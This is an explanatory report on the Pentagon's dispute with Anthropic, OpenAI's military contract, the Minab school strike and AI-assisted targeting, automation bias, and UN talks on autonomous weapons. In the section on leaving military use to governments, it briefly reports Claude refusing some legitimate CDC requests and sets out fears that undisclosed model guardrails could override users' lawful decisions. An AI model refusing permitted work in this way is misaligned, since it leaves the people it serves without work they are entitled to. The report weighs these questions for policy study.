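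The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It considered any lack of advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had since presented its case and Hegseth had refused in June to change his mind. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. The company's campaigning for AI regulation was protected speech, but the majority found no causal link between the campaigning and the exclusion.

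Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that it therefore means deliberate and deceptive subversion and does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority, for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

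Henderson's reading is more persuasive, mainly because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, that counts as manipulating a product to deny some function, so a secretary could use the act against any of them. The majority's practical concern is stronger, since an army cannot plan around a tool without knowing what the next version will refuse to do. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by not renewing the contract. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

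### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different definitions to different orders. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review orders under the broader statute, and that court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using Claude in defence work, but it cannot make them stop using Claude in their other business. Most civilian agencies cannot enforce Trump's ban.

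The rulings disagree about motive, however. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the appeals court found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They differ partly because of what each court reviewed. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the government extended the ban to the housing finance regulator or to contractors' civilian work. Lin's explanation fits those measures better.

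Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, and the parties had that appeal put on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

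The technology trade association CCIA calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they do, the public will learn less about what the armed forces ask AI developers to permit.

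The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and published parts of the contract the next day. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. It barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it referred to existing law on surveillance. OpenAI said it would also supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems on them and keep staff with security clearances involved.

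Critics objected that the weapons clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. The main one is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate" human judgment but not human approval of each strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That would be a protection if a court agreed, but it is not explicit in the published clause.

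In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his opinion alone is weak evidence, but the objection to the clause's wording does not depend on it.

Within days OpenAI changed the contract, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on purchased commercial data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement. This comes fairly close to Anthropic's position on surveillance, though "intentionally" leaves room for data that an agency gathers on Americans while looking for something else. The Pentagon thus accepted a specific limit from OpenAI in one of the two areas where it had refused Anthropic's. This conceded little, because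 OpenAI presented the limit as consistent with existing law and had already accepted the general principle of lawful use.

One advantage of OpenAI's agreement over Anthropic's is that OpenAI might notice a violation if its cloud arrangement works as the company describes, though outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement works that way. Anthropic's policy was stricter, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

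### The case for leaving military use to governments

Voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly, but not the board of an AI company. Congress funds the armed forces and makes the laws that govern them, and military courts can punish soldiers who break the laws of war. A company's usage policy has no such authority. Executives can change it after a dispute with investors, and they may hold views on war that most citizens reject. A country that let suppliers decide how it fights would give control of part of its defence policy to whichever company built the best model.

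There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set limits on military use. The Pentagon buys from thousands of suppliers, and if each wrote its own rules, an officer planning an operation would have to know which rules applied to which component and what a phrase like "mass surveillance" meant in each contract. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the exception procedure would have been unworkable in combat, and a commander would be right to reject it.

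AI makes the problem harder because a developer's values affect the product. A developer can train a model to refuse certain missions on moral grounds, which an aircraft manufacturer cannot do with an aircraft. Lawfare describes the government's fear that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting a company's private morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians. A milder version of this had already happened in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nobody had intended these refusals, and military planners have most reason to fear the unintended kind.

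Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses. This position is stronger than Hegseth's because it gives a reason to stop buying from Anthropic without calling the company an adversary.

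### The case for letting suppliers refuse

When a supplier refuses a use, the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own model. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. A supplier's right to refuse is compatible with the Pentagon's authority over military decisions as long as neither side can punish the other for ending the deal.

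Developers also know things about their models that their customers do not. Anthropic based its proposals on how its models behave, including how they fail, and the engineers who trained a model are well placed to say when it is likely to misidentify a target. An "any lawful use" standard does not address whether a use is safe. A manufacturer that knows a component will fail at high temperature should not sell it for use in a jet engine, even if installing it there is legal.

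Surveillance law may also be out of date, because legislators wrote it when analysing everyone's records would have required an impossible number of people. If technology removes that obstacle, a government can lawfully do what its citizens never agreed to. Elections might eventually correct this, but voters cannot object to secret programmes, and a supplier that questions how its technology is used may be one of the few outsiders who know about them.

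A rule that suppliers must accept every lawful use would also lead the most cautious companies to stop selling to the military, which would then depend on those with the fewest doubts. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta shared this side's concerns about the designation and supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported the company in court, acting in their personal capacities.

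This argument is weaker for suppliers that want to sell a system and still supervise it. A supplier can refuse to sell for a particular use without limiting the government's choices, but keeping the power to grant exceptions during a war would limit them and give the supplier something closer to a share of military command. It would be sounder for both sides to agree on the limits in advance, and for the supplier to describe what the model will refuse and leave the buyer free to test it and to stop using it.

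### What Congress could settle

The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept any lawful use of their AI, while Anthropic fears that the law allows too much. Congress could narrow the disagreement by deciding what the armed forces may do with AI, and its decision would have a democratic authority that Hegseth's memorandum and Anthropic's usage policy both lack.

When the dispute began, no federal statute required a person to approve each lethal strike by an autonomous weapon. Congress had mostly used its annual defence authorisation acts to ask for information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes its directive on autonomy, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2025 act also states a policy that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. These clauses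 help legislators anticipate changes in policy but do not forbid them.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which goes further. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch a nuclear weapon. The first two prohibitions closely match the limits Anthropic wanted. Like other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

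A statute has its own difficulties. Legislators would have to decide whether a ban covers defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Because much of the relevant activity is secret, judges would rarely see a violation, and enforcement would depend on congressional committees, inspectors general and employees willing to report wrongdoing. Congress is also slow, but it can withhold money from a programme that breaks the rules, and a statute would apply whichever company supplied the model.

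### What a contract can limit

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, sells a model to a defence ministry under a contract that forbids its use in autonomous weapons. The ban applies only when the ministry uses Larkfield's model. If the ministry runs the model on a classified network, Larkfield will probably never learn of a breach. If it does, it can sue or end the contract, but by then the ministry may have found another supplier.

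Such a limit works only if all the capable suppliers insist on it. If there are six, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing to sell without the limit, the chance that all six refuse is about 12 per cent. They could raise that chance by agreeing on common terms, but a joint refusal to sell might break competition law. Even if all six refused, the ministry could build its own system from a model that anyone can download.

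Refusal can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not survive such losses, and its executives would negotiate knowing that.

A contract is more useful for delaying a military use of AI than for prohibiting it. Replacing Claude was supposed to take the Pentagon up to six months, so a supplier's refusal can give legislators that much warning. Public pressure can also improve a contract's terms, as it did within days for OpenAI. A clause about reliability gives the buyer specific information about what a model cannot safely do. That information still applies after the buyer changes supplier, unless the new model is better.

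## The Minab school strike and AI that helps choose targets

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not prevent the use of Claude in the war on Iran. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which reportedly ran on Claude at the time, is a decision-support system, so a person formally decides on each strike. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Officials have given the press conflicting accounts of whether AI contributed to the strike.

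### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Google worked on it at first but did not renew its contract after staff protests, and the software company Palantir took over.

Klare (2026) describes the present system in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and the display can also show places on the no-strike list. Since late 2024, commanders have been able to use Claude with Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

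An officer then approves or rejects each proposed target. If the officer approves a target, Maven recommends which unit should attack it, from which direction and with what weapon. The commander can order the strike from the same screen. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work.

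*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one officer had reviewed 1,000 targets in that time without a break, each target would have received about 86 seconds. The military does not say how many reviewers it had. If there were 50, with 25 on duty at any time, each target could have had 36 minutes of one person's attention, or 12 minutes from each of three people checking it separately.

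These figures hold only if the reviewers did all their work on the day. Planners had presumably approved many fixed targets beforehand, which would have allowed more time. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have just over four minutes per target.

### What happened at the school

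The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to it. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. When news of the war arrived, staff began phoning parents, asking them to collect their children. Many parents were still on their way when the first missile hit, at about 11:20. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later.

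Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified by name 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths but in April lowered the figure to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Some articles still report more than 170.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. The open-source investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reports. In March, an official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars.

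In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had been reckless about the risk to civilians. The first finding is compatible with a mistake, since the missiles apparently went where planners sent them and the planners were wrong about what was there. It is harder to say whether that mistake was a crime. Oona Hathaway, an international lawyer at Yale, has said that an honest error would not necessarily be a war crime, but relying on old data with a reckless lack of care might be.

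### The causes officials have given

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use. But a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The New York Times noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy, which used the base, less attention than Iran's missiles. That may be why nobody updated the intelligence.

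People also appear to have missed warnings. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had alerted users that the target information was out of date. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military overlooked a note identifying the building as a school. Both accounts depend largely on unpublished material, so outsiders do not know who could see the warnings or when.

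The role of AI is the least certain part. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But by September, officials were describing to Bloomberg "a cascade of preventable failures" that included over-reliance on AI. They also blamed gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and a late request from President Trump for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to compile targets.

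Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. His claim not to know is believable because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

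These statements could all be true. If Maven copied an old record into a list of targets, it worked as designed but produced a wrong list. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. But nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether Maven proposed the school, only displayed a target that planners had chosen earlier, or had no part in it.

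The investigation's report might answer that. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November.

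### Why the rule on autonomous weapons does not apply

A Tomahawk fired at a building flies to a location that people have chosen, so a ban on autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, would not have prevented the Minab strike.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify what level is appropriate, because a commander defending a ship against a missile has less time to decide than one planning to bomb a building.

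Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon should also operate within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

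On the usual reading, Maven falls outside all this because it is not a weapon. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, including those that find and rank possible targets for the operator. This makes the boundary awkward, because a drone that did this would have to meet the directive's design and testing standards, though it would not need senior review, while headquarters software doing the same job for hundreds of weapons at once would not have to meet those standards. The text under negotiation at the United Nations also concerns weapons.

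The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use, including Maven. It does not define an adequate check of a machine's recommendation, and the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on that check. If an officer approves every target without examining it, a decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon, except for a short delay.

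### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily automation bias. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable.

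*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), a later study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, came closer to targeting. It reports two experiments with a total of 558 people. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians, then classified one of the images from memory. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their minds in most cases. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for their first answers to about 50 per cent for their final ones.

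People do not always defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a brief introduction to a tool like Maven could be worse than none, and that thorough training would help.

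None of these participants were targeting officers working with real intelligence. Professionals may be more careful, although Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots. Officers in a war also work under pressures that no laboratory reproduces, including superiors who want more targets. The experiments make over-reliance a plausible explanation for an error like the one at Minab, but they cannot show that over-reliance occurred there.

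### The military case for the tools

People made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the American account, which China did not accept, the CIA had marked the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that site. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. It was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign, so rushing through a long list of targets cannot explain the mistake.

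Software could catch some of these errors. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. A computer can run that check as thoroughly on the thousandth target as on the first. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes are sensible if the main cause was an old record, but they help less if people ignored warnings, because the new checks will produce more warnings.

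Critics often cite Maven's accuracy. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. They also measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, which does not seem to have been the problem at Minab. The building there was easy to see, but the record of its use was wrong.

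The volume of strikes is a better reason for concern. Semafor points out that automation could be safer on average and still cause deadly errors on a large scale. Suppose planners without AI choose 100 targets a day, and 2 per cent are civilian sites. With AI, they choose 1,000 a day, and 1 per cent are civilian sites. The error rate halves, but the number of civilian sites chosen rises from two a day to ten. If the extra strikes shortened a war, they might save lives overall. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and the war on Iran was still going on nine months later.

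### Rules for decision support

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which many other countries have endorsed. It explicitly covers decision support, and its measures include rigorous testing, documentation that defence staff can audit, and training to reduce automation bias. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argues that such systems should support human judgment rather than replace it. Neither is binding, and the declaration has no inspectors or penalties. Stronger rules would need to cover the following points.

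The system would keep a record of each recommendation, including the data behind it, the age of that data, any warnings on the screen, and the name and decision of everyone who reviewed it. For Minab, such a record would show whether Maven proposed the school as a target and whether an officer saw the warnings, which could clear Palantir or contradict its account. The records would have to stay secret during a war, but investigators and congressional committees could read them.

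**Minimum review.** It would be better to require specific checks than a fixed number of seconds. A time limit would be easy to enforce but nearly useless, since an officer can look at an old map for ten minutes and learn nothing. For a fixed building, a second analyst might have to look at a recent image, consult the no-strike list and resolve any warning about old data. At Minab, seeing the play area in such an image might have been enough to raise a doubt. If these checks took 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, or 42 people each working one eight-hour shift. A large military could staff that, but an inspector general found that the Pentagon no longer had the people or tools to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties. Moving targets and incoming missiles would need a quicker procedure.

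**Testing.** The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Testing the software alone cannot show whether they do. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display, and the military could likewise insert false targets into exercises. Approval rates are a poor substitute for such tests. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian and reviewers reject nothing else, a team that catches 18 of them approves 98.2 per cent of the list, and a team that catches only 8 approves 99.2 per cent. The rates differ by one percentage point, but the second team would hit 12 civilian sites instead of 2.

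In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military published a long, redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people. The charity objected that the military had investigated itself, but the public could read what had gone wrong. Congress could require a similar report within a fixed period whenever a strike kills many civilians, with a section on any software that helped select the target. It could also have an inspector general, rather than the command that ordered the strike, decide what has to stay secret.

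## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapon systems need their own international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The talks cover only weapons, not decision-support software like Maven. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks with wider discussions of military AI.

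On 21 November 2026, after an all-night session, the parties agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people, because states agreed on it before any army had used such a weapon. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. However, a 2003 protocol does cover clearing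 unexploded munitions.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 after three rounds of informal meetings. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 "without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or a political declaration, or not be adopted at all.

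The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. A state can object to the agenda, the experts' report, the mandate for the next round or the final text. The rule has defenders. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, India and South Korea both stressed the value of keeping the major military powers in the talks. Rules that those powers accept would cover most of the weapons that matter. But a government that wants no rules can attend every meeting and voice support for the process without conceding anything.

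### What the draft text would require

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft text after each round of talks. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), starts with a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if a person sets the type of target in advance, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

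The draft prohibits three uses of such weapons:

- using a system that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war);
- using a system whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires;
- using any system to attack civilians or civilian objects.

States must also not make, buy, store or transfer systems that cannot comply with the law, except a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

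All other autonomous weapons would be legal but restricted. The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over their use. A person in a responsible chain of command would have to assess the legal obligations, and commanders would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system could not be allowed to change its own mission significantly, for instance by learning as it goes. Someone would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to disable itself. Before deployment, states would have to review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias.

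The draft's three prohibitions are firm, but they mostly restate existing law. Most of what is new is in the practical measures, which are worded as things states "should" do. Even if states had adopted the text word for word as a treaty, much of it would have been advice.

### Two invented weapons

Suppose an army releases Locust, a swarm of 300 small armed drones, over a city for two weeks with orders to attack enemy fighters. The drones share their observations and keep revising how they identify a fighter, and nobody can recall them. Locust fits the working description, and the draft plainly prohibits its use because no commander could anticipate whom the drones would attack in the second week.

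Picket, a harder case, is a line of automatic guns covering an empty strip of land, three kilometres by one, between two armies. The commander has confirmed that no civilians are there, switches the guns on for six hours, limits them to 20 engagements, and can turn them off by radio. The guns fire at anyone they classify as a person carrying a rifle, and nobody approves the individual shots.

Picket also fits the description, since choosing a type of target in advance does not exempt it. Its effects are fairly predictable, and it meets most of the conditions on area, time and control, so a government could reasonably call it lawful. But the draft also tells states to restrict these weapons to "military objects", and it is unclear whether that rules out firing at people.

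The law of war also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Suppose 20 people enter the strip in six hours, of whom 15 are attacking and 5 are trying to surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. If Picket recognises such people 80 per cent of the time, it will on average shoot one of the five. A frightened sentry at night might do worse, but he can hear someone shout, and a court can ask him afterwards why he fired.

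### The deletions of September 2026

In July the chair circulated a draft final report that kept most of these provisions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it a strong and sufficient basis for a treaty and urged states to preserve its main elements, including requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in overseeing the law of war.)

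States removed several of those elements on the last day of the session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the deletions, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The other deletions covered predictable and reliable operation and ethical considerations, according to 高. The United Nations had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had left the room. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

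The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down. The report still calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and it states that responsibility cannot pass to machines. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC later complained that the group had only confirmed general principles and had dropped a proposed ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support. France's delegate listed other gaps, including the lack of limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

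Locust would still be illegal, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The deletions matter more for a weapon like Picket, whose legality depends on how reliably it works and who has checked this.

The American position is odd because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to the ones US diplomats deleted. In June President Trump ordered the government to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published an update by late September, as 高 notes. If the United States wants freedom to loosen its rules, other states have a stronger reason to want those rules in a treaty.

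### Human control as a legal standard

Campaigners have argued since 2013 for "meaningful human control", and the ICRC also uses the phrase. The United States has generally preferred the term "human judgment", and the experts' text refers to both judgment and control. Italy's delegate said in September that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

Neither phrase settles much by itself. To apply either one, a court or a military lawyer would have to ask whether the commander understood what the weapon would do in those surroundings and had set its targets and limits, and whether anyone could stop it in time. Picket's commander could answer yes to all three questions for the strip as a whole, but not for any single shot, because the gun fires before anyone can intervene. Whether people would allow Picket therefore depends on whether they think control over the strip is enough or want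 control over each death.

Vagueness is a weak objection to a standard of human control. Courts have long applied terms such as "reasonable care" because cases and detailed rules have established what those terms require. The measures in the December draft would have started to establish what human control requires. Without them, an army could claim that pressing a launch button counts as control over everything that follows.

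### What the main parties want

Russia opposes any new restriction. Its delegate said in September that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits, and that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians. Russia accepts that human control is important but thinks each state should choose its own methods, which would let armies set the standard meant to constrain them. Russia also insists that the convention, where it has a veto, is the only suitable forum.

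The United States made a more detailed case in a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that a non-binding instrument is best because states can revise it as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that well-designed autonomous functions can lower the risk to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The first version of the instrument would be ready by the end of 2029.

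China's position is harder to classify. Its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Locust has all five features. Picket can be stopped, so it would probably fall outside the ban, as would almost any weapon an army would want to buy. China can therefore support a prohibition in principle with little effect on its own programmes.

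Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should resolve the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Austria added that countries need legal clarity, because many national interpretations would undermine the law.

The ICRC wants the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists would acquire them. The ICRC also wants the draft to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops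 in the morning may be taking children home by the afternoon. After the November conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a binding treaty and objects on principle to machines reducing people to data and killing them on that basis. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, argues that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not in wide use.

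### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

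Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, a year later than the seven states wanted (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed his proposal early in the week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations that followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and fits the final document. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, a new text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions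 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
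| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
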